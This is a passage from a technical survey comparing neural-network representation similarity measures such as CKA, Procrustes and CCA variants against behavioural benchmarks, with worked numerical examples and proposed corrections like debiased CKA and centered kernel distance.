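CKA scores only 0.751 there, even though its distance to the original grows with every deletion, which should give a correct order. However, nine tenths of the set comes from models other than the one that supplies the reference. For those models, deleting a few hundred small components hardly changes CKA, so slight differences between seeds can decide the ranking. The gap between CKA and PWCCA is widest in the last layer, where CKA scores 0.766 and PWCCA 0.955.

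HANS is better evidence of a weakness that matters, because nobody damaged these models on purpose. The results by layer are more interesting than the average. Here they are for five of the 12 layers, with plain CCA (the mean correlation, without projection weighting) added:

| Layer | CKA | Procrustes | PWCCA | Plain CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.361 | 0.425 | 0.405 | 0.388 |
| 4 | 0.506 | 0.543 | 0.552 | 0.555 |
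| 7 | 0.658 | 0.647 | 0.647 | 0.653 |
| 9 | 0.419 | 0.589 | 0.641 | 0.662 |
| 12 | 0.192 | 0.465 | 0.574 | 0.609 |
| Average of all 12 | 0.462 | 0.551 | 0.568 | 0.581 |

CKA performs slightly better than the others in layers 6 and 7, but its performance then drops sharply. One possible reason is that all 100 models learned the same three-way classification, so the largest components near the output probably separate the three labels in much the same way in every model. The differences between models that do well on HANS and those that don't would then have to lie in smaller components. No published work appears to have tested this explanation on these models.

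Ding and colleagues resampled the 100 models 2,000 times to see whether the differences between measures could be due to chance. In layers 8 to 12, PWCCA was significantly better than Procrustes, and Procrustes was significantly better than CKA. In the earlier layers, only some differences were significant. They didn't run this check on the layer-depth and deletion benchmarks, where many representations share a seed and so are not independent.

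Plain CCA has the highest average on HANS, even though it ignores variance. This seems to contradict the layer 7 test, where sensitivity to small components was a fault. The models' starting points may explain the difference. The models in the layer 7 test were pretrained separately, so their small components could differ by chance. The HANS models all started from the same network, so any difference in their small components must come from fine-tuning.

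*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) gives another reason why HANS might suit a similarity measure. The models that do relatively well on these sentences use syntax, while the ones that fail treat a sentence more or less as an unordered bag of words. According to Juneja and colleagues, whom the paper cites, the two groups also occupy separate basins of the loss landscape, which are low-error regions in the space of possible weights. A measure could score well on HANS largely by telling the two kinds of model apart, without ranking the models within each kind.

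The HANS result complicates the idea of specificity. In their first test, Ding and colleagues treated any response to a change of seed as an error, but here some of that response tracks a real difference in behaviour. They also point out that the measures detected this difference even though they were computed only from activations on MNLI sentences, not HANS sentences.

### A second group's results

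In *GULP*, Boix-Adserà, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) repeated the language benchmarks except for component deletion, using 50 of the HANS models instead of 100. On HANS, the CCA measures and Procrustes again had the highest correlations among the existing measures, ahead of CKA. On the stress tests, no measure had a large correlation. Because most of the models were the same, these results confirm the original calculations more than they extend the findings to new networks.

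Boix-Adserà and colleagues also tested their own distance, GULP, which was not in the original study. It compares the predictions that ridge regression makes from two layers, taking the worst case over all targets of limited size. The regression's penalty on large weights, λ, is adjustable. As with the ridge readouts in the section on high-variance directions, a small λ brings GULP close to CCA and a large one brings it close to CKA. In their tests, GULP did best on layer depth with a large λ and was among the best measures on HANS with a small λ.

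This suggests that different benchmarks call for different weightings of the same components. Giving small directions little weight helps a measure tell layers apart across separately pretrained models, but makes it worse at detecting what fine-tuning changed. If so, no fixed weighting would be best on every benchmark, and Procrustes may have a good average simply because its weighting is intermediate.

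### How much the numbers can bear

The 97% figure depends as much on how similar the seeds are as on CKA itself. By the truncation formula from the section on high-variance directions, CKA detects a deletion when the remaining share of Σλ² falls below the square of the CKA between seeds. Suppose there are 768 components whose variances fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. If the CKA between seeds is 0.9, the deletion becomes detectable only when two components are left. If it is 0.995, the deletion becomes detectable when about 55 are left, or after 93% have been deleted. With a spectrum like this, CKA detects the deletion only after most components are gone, for any realistic baseline.

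The high scores on layer depth also call for caution. Probe accuracy in BERT changes a lot with depth and only a little with the seed, so a measure scores well if its distances grow with the number of layers between two representations. The difference between two layer numbers, which uses no activations, would probably score well too. Correlations of 0.876 and 0.905 show that CKA orders layers sensibly, but they are weak evidence that it would detect a difference in what two networks have learned at the same depth.

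The evidence at a fixed depth comes from HANS and the challenge sets, and it is much less encouraging for every measure. Ding and colleagues suggest that accuracies on the challenge sets may vary too little, or that separate pretraining and fine-tuning seeds are harder to account for together. In the ResNet set, for example, the networks' accuracies on ordinary test images have a standard deviation of 0.2 points. This set also supplies 26,600 of the 30,480 examples the paper counts in its benchmarks, so the total makes the evidence for ranking the measures look larger than it is.

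The HANS and challenge benchmarks also compare representations from a single layer with the accuracy of the whole model, whereas a probe's accuracy is specific to one layer. If two models differ because of something that happens in layer 10, a good measure should find their second layers similar, but it would score worse on the benchmark for doing so.

Accuracy only partly describes behaviour, even for a whole model. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt use it because models that differ in accuracy must process the data differently. But models with nearly equal accuracy can also behave differently. The average pair of McCoy and colleagues' fine-tuned models disagreed on about 7% of the MNLI examples. Detecting those disagreements would lower a distance measure's score on a benchmark based on MNLI accuracy.

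Feng and colleagues proposed in 2020 to define the distance between two layers as the difference in their accuracy on a few probing tasks, instead of comparing the geometry of their representations. Ding and colleagues reply that a handful of probes may miss important differences, and that a measure based on the representation itself can lead researchers to behaviours they hadn't thought to test. Their fine-tuned BERTs are a good example, because you can't tell from the models' MNLI accuracies how widely their HANS accuracies vary.

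The models were small even in 2021, and all the language models were BERTs with 8 or 12 layers. Researchers now use CKA well outside that range. Usama and Chang made it their primary metric for 14 recent language models, measured at the last token of each prompt, and added a nearest-neighbour measure and a variant of CCA as checks. Ding and colleagues' correlations can't tell us how well CKA tracks behaviour there. Models with massive activations could have even more of their variance in a few directions than BERT does, which would make CKA's neglect of small components worse, but that needs its own test. (The next section covers later benchmarks, including some on larger models.)

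Ding and colleagues acknowledge that they considered only a few kinds of variation and behaviour. They propose adding networks trained on more or less data, on shuffled labels, from chosen starting points or with different architectures. They also propose adding other behaviours, such as how well a network learns new tasks.

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt see their study as part of a wider check on interpretability research. Many interpretability tools are used to audit models, but it is often unclear what they reliably detect. In what the researchers call a "counter-audit", they collect models whose behaviour is known to differ and test whether a tool detects the difference. They suggest that the same approach could test tools that explain individual predictions, using models with a planted backdoor that makes them misclassify certain inputs. A sound explanation of such a model's predictions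 ought to reveal the backdoor.

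## What later comparisons with behaviour found

Ding and colleagues judged similarity measures mainly by accuracy, either a linear probe's or the whole model's. Later studies tested many more measures and compared them with other kinds of behaviour. Some researchers switched off neurons and observed how the network itself performed, some looked at individual predictions, and others joined parts of two networks to see whether the combination still worked. CKA usually does well in these comparisons, but its lead depends on the models and on what counts as behaviour.

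### Deleting neurons

A linear probe shows what can be read from a layer, but the rest of the network may not use that information. Hayne, Jung and Carter (2024), in *Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?*, examined this difference in convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. They switched off groups of neurons and measured how much the performance of the network itself and of a linear decoder changed. Then they checked how well each similarity measure captured the two changes.

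On average, Procrustes and CKA did better than regularized versions of CCA, but their advantage shrank when the measures were judged against the network's performance instead of the decoder's. Every measure tracked the decoder's performance better than the network's.

Suppose a layer has 100 uncorrelated neurons of equal variance, and the next layer has zero weights on half of them. Deleting the 50 unused neurons leaves all outputs unchanged, while deleting the other 50 makes a network without skip connections give the same output for every input. In both cases, CKA and Procrustes similarity between the intact and damaged layers are √(50/100) ≈ 0.71. No measure computed only from this layer's activations can distinguish the two deletions. A newly trained probe can lose information from either deletion, so its accuracy is easier for these measures to track.

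Deletion also has a weakness as a test, because it gives the later layers activations unlike any they received in training. Performance may drop for that reason as well as from the loss of information.

Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, compared eight measures on intact vision models. They reasoned that if models behave differently, their representations should also differ. Linear CKA and Procrustes agreed best with behaviour and best separated trained from untrained models. Linear predictivity, a linear-regression measure common in neuroscience, agreed only moderately with behaviour.

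### Individual predictions

Counting the inputs on which two networks' predictions differ is more informative than comparing their accuracies. Applying CKA to the networks' outputs does not give this count. Klabunde and colleagues point out in their survey that a measure that ignores the order of neurons can treat opposite predictions as equivalent. If two classifiers are identical except that one swaps the outputs for cat and dog, the CKA between their outputs is 1.

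In 2022, Barannikov and colleagues tested their own measure, representation topology divergence (RTD), against disagreement between predictions. RTD compares how inputs link into clusters as the maximum distance for a link grows. It correlated better than CKA with the disagreement between trained image networks, and the correlation was strong. *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (2023), a survey of such methods, cautions that this relationship needs more experiments. RTD no longer led in the next benchmark, which included some of those experiments.

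### The ReSi benchmark

Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*, compared 24 measures on 14 architectures and seven data sets. Seven of the architectures are image classifiers, three are language models and four are graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a network, such as papers linked by citations. All comparisons are between models of the same architecture, or between layers of one model.

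The benchmark has two kinds of ground truth. For the first, which they call grounding by prediction, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues trained ten models per data set that differed only in their random seeds. They then computed the rank correlation between how similar the models' representations were and how much the models differed in either accuracy or individual outputs. They measured the difference in outputs by the share of inputs on which the predicted classes differ and by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models assign to the classes.

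Here are the correlations for one example from each domain: GraphSAGE on a network of Flickr images, BERT on the film reviews of SST-2, and ResNet-18 on 100 ImageNet classes. A higher number means the measure correlates more strongly with behaviour. Jaccard similarity is the average overlap between each input's ten nearest neighbours in the two representations.

| Behaviour | Model | CKA | Procrustes | PWCCA | Jaccard | RTD |
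|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GraphSAGE | 0.27 | 0.28 | −0.05 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Accuracy | BERT | −0.06 | −0.14 | −0.33 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Accuracy | ResNet-18 | 0.36 | 0.21 | −0.02 | −0.11 | 0.09 |
| Predicted probabilities | GraphSAGE | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.42 | −0.14 |
| Predicted probabilities | BERT | 0.48 | 0.40 | −0.32 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Predicted probabilities | ResNet-18 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.36 | −0.18 |

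CKA beats RTD on predicted probabilities in all three examples. Barannikov and colleagues' result may hold for their own networks and definition of disagreement, but it doesn't seem to be general.

For BERT models, CKA fails to track differences in accuracy but tracks differences in predictions moderately well. A researcher who tested only accuracy would have concluded that CKA misses the functional differences between these models. PWCCA does worse than CKA on predictions, since the pairs of BERT models it rates as more similar tend to make less similar predictions.

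Small differences in this table don't mean much. Ten models give 45 pairs, and each model appears in nine of them, so the pairs are not independent. The usual significance tests for correlations assume independence, so they will overstate the significance of the results.

For the second kind of ground truth, grounding by design, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues built groups of models that ought to differ and checked whether models from the same group scored as more similar than models from different groups. They did this in three ways:

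- They replaced some or all of the training labels with random ones.
- They planted a shortcut in the training data, a feature that gives away the correct label, and varied how often it was right.
- They varied the amount of data augmentation, meaning altered copies of the training examples.

In a fourth test, similarity should fall as two layers of one network get further apart. The other tests all use representations from the last hidden layer.

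The first three tests sort all pairs of models from most to least similar and score the order by the area under the precision-recall curve. The score is 1 if every same-group pair comes before every mixed pair. A random order scores about the fraction of pairs that are same-group, which is 0.17 for five groups of five models and 0.44 for two groups of five. The layer test uses a rank correlation, so its chance level is 0.

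| Test | Model | CKA | Procrustes | PWCCA | Jaccard | RTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | GraphSAGE | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Random labels | BERT | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| Random labels | ResNet-18 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shortcuts | GraphSAGE | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Shortcuts | BERT | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Shortcuts | ResNet-18 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
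| Augmentation | GraphSAGE | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Augmentation | BERT | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Augmentation | ResNet-18 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Layer distance | GraphSAGE | 0.89 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Layer distance | BERT | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.39 |
| Layer distance | ResNet-18 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.97 |

In the ReSi test, CKA perfectly separates the ResNets by how random their labels were. This doesn't contradict the high CKA that Davari and colleagues found between such networks, because they looked at early layers, while ReSi uses the last hidden layer, which depends much more on the labels. ReSi also checks only the order of the scores, so CKA can separate groups perfectly even if all its values are high.

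CKA's clearest failure here is on the shortcut test with BERT. Researchers would like to use a similarity score to tell whether a model has learned the task or a giveaway feature, and Jaccard is noticeably better for this than CKA.

Averaged over all tests, data sets and architectures, CKA ranks first of the 24 measures for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard does best for vision, and neighbour-based measures do well for graphs. Procrustes is always in the top half. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues conclude that no measure is best everywhere. For language models, they recommend CKA or distance correlation, a related measure based on distances between inputs.

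These ranks depend on the assumption that models in the same group are alike. That assumption is doubtful for networks that memorized random labels, since two such networks may have little in common. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues checked that the models behaved as intended, but acknowledge that they can't fully control what a model learns.

### Joining two networks

Model stitching tests directly whether one network can use another's representation. We take the first layers of one trained network and the last layers of a second, freeze both, and train a simple layer between them. This stitching layer is usually an affine map, which multiplies the activations by a matrix and adds a constant vector. If the combined network works about as well as the second network did alone, the two representations are compatible.

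An affine map can undo any invertible linear change, including those that lower CKA, so stitching and CKA must sometimes disagree. In the earlier example of a layer of 100 ReLU neurons, multiplying one neuron by 10 and adjusting its outgoing weights lowered CKA with the original to 0.20. A stitching layer only has to divide that neuron by 10 for the combined network to reproduce the original's outputs exactly. Stitching can also fail when CKA is high. Deleting 99 small components of a representation left CKA at 0.995, but no affine map can restore the information they contained, so stitching fails if the end model depends on it.

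Stitching can also succeed too easily. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) stitched together models with very different biases, and even fed clustered random noise into networks trained on ImageNet or on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Noise can work because the stitching layer only has to send each cluster to a point that the end model assigns to the right class. An affine map can send ten cluster centres in general position to any ten points, given at least nine dimensions. CKA does not rule out this problem, because if both layers arrange the inputs in the same ten tight, equally spaced clusters, their Gram matrices are proportional and CKA is 1, whatever the clusters were made from.

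Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, tried to close this gap by testing what each network ignores. Their method has four steps:

1. For each training image x, start from random noise and adjust it until the front model's activations at the chosen layer are almost the same as for x. Call the result x′.
2. Run the end model by itself on x′ and record how it responds.
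3. Train the stitching layer so that the combined network responds to x′ in the same way.
4. Measure on ordinary test images how well the combined network's predicted probabilities agree with the end model's.

The front model represents x′ and x the same way. If the end model does too, the stitching layer learns the same map as it would from real images. But if the end model represents x′ differently from x, the layer learns a wrong map and agreement on real images falls.

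In the main test, Athanasiadis and colleagues stitched several ResNet-18 front models into one CIFAR-10 network. One front model had learned to classify images by a coloured pixel that gave away the class. Ordinary stitching still gave it a high similarity score with that network in the deep layers, but under the new method agreement quickly fell to chance. The new method also largely stopped the stitching layer from using giveaway pixels that neither network had seen in training.

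Athanasiadis and colleagues then compared the stitching scores with CKA, on both ordinary and generated images. The front model's Gram matrix is nearly the same for the generated images as for the real ones, so any change in the CKA score must come from the end model. Both CKA and stitching revealed differences on the generated images that they had missed on the ordinary ones. But the two scores could still differ considerably on the generated images, and Athanasiadis and colleagues conclude that stitching adds information that CKA lacks. They show this in plots and don't report a correlation, so it is hard to say how often a researcher would draw different conclusions from the two scores.

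Jones and colleagues reported in 2022, using CKA on generated images, that robust networks resemble one another more than ordinary networks do. Robust networks are trained on images slightly altered to cause mistakes. Invariance-aware stitching gives the same result as CKA, but ordinary stitching mostly does not show it.

A stitching score is easier to interpret than a CKA score, because 95% agreement describes how the combined network behaves and a CKA of 0.95 does not. However, Athanasiadis and colleagues had no independent standard for functional similarity to check their method against, and they tested only image classifiers. For one vision transformer, a version of the method failed even when the front and end models were identical.

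### Language models

CKA ranked first for language in ReSi, in tests on BERT, its variant ALBERT and SmolLM2-1.7B, a text-generating model with 1.7 billion parameters. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues fine-tuned all three to classify film reviews or pairs of sentences. Because these models are fairly small and had only a handful of possible answers, the result is limited evidence of how well CKA would track differences in what larger models write.

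The tests on larger models described earlier are less encouraging. Usama and Chang found that CKA was higher on problems where two models' answers differed than on problems where they matched. This is weaker evidence than a ranking of model pairs on the same inputs, because different sets of problems can have different chance levels. Tang and colleagues tested the fingerprinting method REEF on pairs of models known to be related or unrelated, and every unrelated pair scored above the threshold.

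CKA can rank models well even when a threshold fails to separate them. For example, unrelated models can score above the threshold and still be easy to tell from derived models that score 0.99. ReSi tests only rankings, so doing well on it doesn't mean that any particular CKA value is a safe cutoff.

### Why the rankings change

Several of these studies, using different methods, found that CKA and Procrustes track behaviour better than CCA measures do. Hayne and colleagues found this on average, and in the ReSi examples above CKA beats PWCCA in 15 of 18 rows. The main exception is Ding and colleagues' test of 100 fine-tuned BERTs on misleading sentences, where PWCCA and plain CCA did best.

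Those 100 models shared one pretrained network, which probably kept chance differences out of the small components that CCA weights heavily, whereas the BERT models in ReSi had separate pretraining seeds. This difference can't fully explain CKA's lead in language, because the ALBERT models shared a starting point, as did the SmolLM2 models.

The comparisons disagree on whether CKA or Procrustes does better. CKA is ahead in 10 of the 18 ReSi rows, Procrustes is ahead in six, and the other two are ties. In the 2021 benchmarks, Procrustes had the better language average.

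How well a similarity measure correlates with behaviour also depends on how much the models differ in behaviour. Suppose the distance between two networks is the sum of a part that follows their difference in behaviour and an unrelated part that varies just as much. The distance then correlates at 0.71 with the difference in behaviour. If the differences in behaviour become ten times smaller and the unrelated part stays the same, the correlation falls to 0.10, though the measure is no worse. Models that differ only in their seeds are close to the second case, while a set of models with some trained on correct labels and others on random ones is closer to the first. That may be why CKA scores 1.00 on one ReSi test for ResNet-18 and only 0.36 on another.

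The choice of model pairs can also affect the correlations. Ding and colleagues measured every distance from the most accurate model. The ReSi accuracy test instead uses all pairs, including pairs of poor models, which should make high correlations harder to reach.

Preprocessing can change a result as much as the choice of measure. ReSi includes two versions of the Procrustes distance, and the only difference is that one first scales each representation to the same overall size. Without scaling, the score for detecting random labels in BERT rises from 0.49 to 0.86, but the correlation with GraphSAGE's predictions falls from 0.63 to −0.18. CKA always ignores overall size, and its centering step also removes the average activation vector. Yet the mean cosine similarity between this average and each input's vector scores 0.96 on BERT's random labels, compared with 0.59 for CKA. Some of the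 information that distinguishes these models is therefore in what CKA discards.

Klabunde, Wald and colleagues ran GULP, the ridge-regression distance from the previous section, with no penalty on the weights, which makes it behave much like CCA, so its poor results in ReSi don't show how it would do with a penalty. In the layer test for convolutional networks, they also had to rearrange the activations for measures that need more inputs than neurons. The gap between PWCCA's 0.11 and CKA's 0.87 for ResNet-18 may be partly due to this difference in the data.

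Finally, a ranking from models of one architecture may not hold across architectures. Two ResNet-18s have layers of the same width, and often similar participation ratios, so the chance level of CKA is about the same for every pair. Across architectures, one pair can score higher than another just because its layers spread their variance over more directions. ReSi contains no such comparisons, though researchers rely on them when they use CKA to argue that different families of models are converging.

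## Corrected versions of CKA and other measures

Outliers, dominant directions, rescaled neurons and small samples distort CKA for different reasons, so correcting for one usually doesn't fix the others. Some remedies change how we compute CKA, while others replace it with a measure that weights the data differently.

### Debiased CKA and outliers

Debiased CKA lowers the chance level in small samples, but it also removes the effect of some outliers. It replaces the ordinary HSIC with an estimator that Song and colleagues published in 2012, which Xiong and colleagues write as

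HSIC = [ tr(K̃L̃) + (1ᵀK̃1)(1ᵀL̃1) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2 · 1ᵀK̃L̃1 / (n − 2) ] / (n(n − 3))

Here K̃ and L̃ are the two Gram matrices with every diagonal entry set to zero, and 1 is a column of ones. The second and third terms do the centering, so the activations don't need to be centered first.

If input i moves a distance c along a unit vector v that is orthogonal to all the activation vectors, its dot product with any other input j becomes xᵢ·xⱼ + c(v·xⱼ), which equals xᵢ·xⱼ because v·xⱼ = 0. Only the dot product of input i with itself changes, from ‖xᵢ‖² to ‖xᵢ‖² + c². The estimator sets this diagonal entry to zero, so the score stays the same however large c is.

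If we move two inputs along the same v, their dot product also grows by c². This entry is off the diagonal, so the estimator counts it. The table shows the difference for 1,000 inputs and a participation ratio of 25, with each displacement 25 times the typical norm. In the first pair of columns, two nearly unrelated layers (CKA 0.10) share the outliers. In the second pair, the layers are identical except that only one has the outliers.

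| Displaced inputs | Unrelated layers, ordinary CKA | Unrelated layers, debiased CKA | Identical layers, ordinary CKA | Identical layers, debiased CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| Ten, each in its own direction | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| Two, in the same direction | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.16 | 0.22 |

Ten outliers in ten perpendicular directions do not affect debiased CKA, but two in the same direction almost determine its value. Trained networks tend to produce outliers that share a direction, which is why the block structure appeared in heatmaps that Nguyen and colleagues computed with debiased CKA.

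Debiased CKA also doesn't fully protect against a single outlier that moves along a direction in which the other inputs vary. Moving an input by cv changes its dot product with each other input xⱼ by c(v·xⱼ). In the identical-layers case, moving one input by 25 typical norms along one of the 25 existing directions lowers debiased CKA to about two thirds and ordinary CKA to about 0.3.

Davari and colleagues trained networks to produce chosen heatmaps even with the debiased estimator, so debiasing doesn't prevent manipulation. They used ordinary CKA when they moved points by hand, and the debiased version would probably have fallen less when they displaced a single image.

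Debiasing does not change the squared weighting of variances, so deleting small components still barely changes the score, and rescaling a single neuron can still change it.

### Leaving out points or components

Leaving out extreme inputs works on groups of outliers as well as single ones. Nguyen and colleagues ranked the test images by position along the first component of one layer inside the block, then left out the same extreme images in every layer. In a wide network with many dominant images, the heatmap changed only modestly when they left out 20% of the images instead of 10%.

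The rows of the two tables have to keep matching, so an input that is extreme in either layer has to be removed from both. If blue images are extreme in one network and white images in another, comparing the networks requires removing both groups. After removing these inputs, we also have to center the activations again. If 10% of the inputs lie 8 typical norms away in one direction, they pull the mean by 0.8 norms, and the remaining inputs stay offset by that amount until we subtract their own mean.

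Deleting the top principal component keeps all the inputs but discards every input's position along that direction, including the positions of ordinary inputs. It also tends to leave the next component dominant. In a layer whose variances fall off as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, the first component makes up 92% of Σλ², and after it is deleted, the second makes up 76% of the remainder.

Deleting the top component from each layer creates a further problem when the layers rank their components differently. Suppose two layers share components A and B, with variances 10 and 9 in the first layer and 9 and 10 in the second. Their CKA is 180/181, or 0.99. Deleting each layer's top component leaves only B in the first and only A in the second, so CKA drops to 0. Choosing the component in one layer and removing that same pattern of positions from both Gram matrices avoids this.

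Neither kind of deletion shows that the original score was wrong. The extreme inputs may reflect a real feature, as the blue backgrounds did, and a massive activation may be part of how a language model works. The scores before and after deletion measure different things, and a reader needs both.

### Normalizing and clipping activations

Dividing each activation vector by its length puts all inputs at the same distance from the origin. An outlier then counts for about as much as any other input, even if it shares its direction with others. A large group of inputs with similar directions still matters, because its members end up close together.

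In the earlier example of two nearly unrelated layers, moving 1% of the inputs very far in one shared direction in both layers leaves CKA at 0.10 after normalization. Moving 10% of the inputs raises it to 0.28, and moving half raises it to 0.88. Normalization should therefore remove most of the distortion in a language model where one token in 128 has a massive activation.

However, normalization discards information. If we take two identical layers and move the activations for half the inputs very far in only one of them, those activations become nearly indistinguishable from each other after normalization, and CKA between the layers is 0.19. The length of an activation vector can also affect the network's output. For example, doubling the input to a linear output layer without biases doubles every class score and makes the predicted probabilities more extreme. Lengths also depend on where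 the origin is, so adding the same vector to every activation before normalizing can change the score, although it doesn't change ordinary CKA.

Clipping limits individual values rather than whole vectors. Wang and colleagues clipped features at the 95th percentile of absolute values, then scaled each vector to length 1 and computed debiased CKA. If one cutoff applies to all activations, clipping also limits a neuron whose activations are far larger than the others'. In the earlier example of a layer with 100 uncorrelated neurons, multiplying one neuron's activations by 10 lowered CKA to 0.20. If the activations are normally distributed, clipping both versions first raises CKA to about 0.95. Clipping would help much less if half of the neurons were amplified, because most of their values would fall below the cutoff.

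### Narrow kernels

An RBF kernel limits the effect of a single outlier. With a bandwidth of 0.2 times the median distance, CKA was also unaffected by the shift between Davari and colleagues' two cubes. But unless many inputs lie close together, the kernel matrix at this bandwidth is nearly the identity, so ordinary CKA is near 1 for almost any two layers.

Debiasing removes the 1s on the diagonal of the kernel matrix, but the score then depends on the few closest pairs and varies a lot with which inputs are chosen. Nguyen and colleagues raised their batch size from 256 to 1,000 images to reduce this variance.

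Davari and colleagues' objection that this bandwidth is less informative rests partly on Kornblith and colleagues' layer-matching test. But a measure does well on that test by capturing the overall arrangement of a layer, and a narrow kernel can detect differences that linear CKA misses. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* tested 64 vision models on 23 data sets to see whether pairs of models that are similar on one data set are also similar on others. Under linear CKA, models trained on the 1,000-class version of ImageNet were more consistent than models trained on the version with roughly 21,000 classes. The narrow kernel reversed the order, possibly because telling so many classes apart requires finer detail. The study's main finding, that the training objective matters more than architecture or size, held with both kernels.

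A bandwidth of 0.4 times the median gave results much closer to those of linear CKA. As the kernel narrows, the relationships between inputs that count towards the score change gradually, so no bandwidth removes the effect of outliers and leaves linear CKA otherwise unchanged.

### Procrustes and shape metrics

The Procrustes distance reduces the influence of large components by weighting them by their variance instead of their squared variance. Outliers still affect it, but less than they affect CKA. For two layers with 25 equally large components, each correlating at 0.32 with its counterpart in the other layer, CKA is 0.10 and the Procrustes similarity is 0.32. If both layers displace the same input, out of 1,000, by 25 times the typical norm, CKA rises to 0.92 and the Procrustes similarity to 0.58.

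*Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kunz and colleagues, 2021) placed the Procrustes distance in a larger family. Each distance in the family is defined by a set of transformations to ignore, and is the distance that remains between two tables of activations after the transformation in that set that best aligns them. If the set consists of rotations and reflections, the result is the Procrustes distance. *Representational dissimilarity metric spaces for stochastic neural networks* (2022) explains that CKA needs no such alignment because it compares Gram matrices.

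The family has a Euclidean and an angular version. According to *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* (2023), only the Euclidean one depends on the overall scale of the activations. *Neural Networks as Paths through the Space of Representations* (2022) describes a further setting, called partial whitening, which controls how much the variances count by replacing each singular value σ with ασ + (1 − α). At α = 1 this gives Procrustes, and at α = 0 all directions count equally, as in CCA.

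These distances satisfy the triangle inequality, meaning that the distance from X to Z is never more than the distance from X to Y plus the distance from Y to Z, but 1 − CKA can violate it. Suppose X has a single component, Z has a single component uncorrelated with it, and Y contains both with equal variance. CKA is 0.71 between X and Y and between Y and Z, but 0 between X and Z. Using 1 − CKA, the distances from X to Y and from Y to Z add up to 0.59, while the distance from X to Z is 1. A clustering method could then place X and Z in one group because both are close to Y.

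Williams and colleagues checked how often this happens when we subtract a similarity from 1, using a similarity based on aligned activations rather than CKA. In recordings from the Allen Brain Observatory, 17 of 1,128 pairs took part in at least one violation. In NAS-Bench-101, a collection of image classifiers with different architectures, about 10% of 100,000 sampled pairs did. Taking the arccosine of the similarity, instead of subtracting it from 1, removes all the violations.

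The same correction works for CKA. Xiong and colleagues point out that arccos(CKA) satisfies the triangle inequality, and the angles in the example, 45°, 45° and 90°, just satisfy it. Someone who needs a proper distance can therefore still use CKA, but converting the score to an angle doesn't make it less sensitive to outliers.

Shape metrics also work for layers of different widths. We can add columns of zeros to the narrower table, and *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (2023) shows that the triangle inequality still holds.

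Procrustes similarity also has a chance level, which can be higher than CKA's. For two unrelated layers, each with 25 equally large components, compared on 1,000 inputs, CKA averages 0.025 and Procrustes similarity about 0.13. The Procrustes score adds up small random correlations directly, while CKA squares them first, which makes them smaller.

### Mutual nearest neighbours

A more drastic way to limit the influence of outliers is to discard distances and keep only their order. The mutual nearest-neighbour score compares each input's k nearest neighbours in one layer with its k nearest in the other. It is the number of neighbours that appear in both lists, divided by k and averaged over all inputs. Huh and colleagues used such a measure in 2024 to argue that models are converging.

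Suppose k = 10 and two layers represent 1,000 inputs identically, except that one layer moves a single input a large distance c, orthogonally to the rest. The move adds c² to all of that input's squared distances, so its own list of nearest neighbours stays the same. The input disappears from about ten other lists, each of which still agrees on nine neighbours out of ten, so the score falls from 1 to about 0.999. If an arbitrary half of the inputs moves together, each input keeps about five of its ten neighbours, so the score is about 0.5, while CKA approaches 0.

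The chance level, meaning the expected overlap after we shuffle the rows of one table, is exactly k/(n − 1), or 0.01 here. It doesn't depend on the number of neurons or the participation ratio, so raw scores are easier to compare across models than CKA scores are, as long as k and n stay the same.

But the measure doesn't show whether two layers arrange distant groups alike. If each input's ten neighbours are all in its own class, we can rearrange the ten classes in any way that keeps them apart, and the score remains 1. The measure also treats a neighbour that is barely closer than the next input the same as one that is much closer. In data like the two cubes, where most distances are nearly equal, a small amount of noise can therefore change many of the neighbour lists. Rescaling a neuron can also change the score, because a neuron with large enough values determines by itself which inputs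 are closest.

### Centered kernel distance

Centered kernel distance (CKD) addresses sampling error. Xiong and colleagues first divide each Gram matrix by the number of neurons and then compute

CKD² = HSIC(K, K) + HSIC(L, L) − 2 · HSIC(K, L)

This is the squared distance between the two centered matrices, up to a constant, whereas CKA is the cosine of the angle between them. Because CKD² is a sum rather than a ratio, adding unbiased estimates of its terms gives an unbiased estimate of CKD². The estimator leaves out pairs that match an input with itself and, in the first two terms, pairs that match a neuron with itself.

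Xiong and colleagues also prove a bound on the variance of this estimate. If ε is 1/n + 1/p₁ + 1/p₂, with n inputs and p₁ and p₂ recorded neurons, the variance is at most a constant times CKD² · ε + ε². This rate doesn't depend on the dimension of the input space. Sampling more inputs eventually stops helping if the number of neurons stays small, so they recommend using about as many neurons as inputs. In a comparison of six monkey brain recordings and four artificial networks, a modest increase to 100 neurons improved the estimates even with only 100 images.

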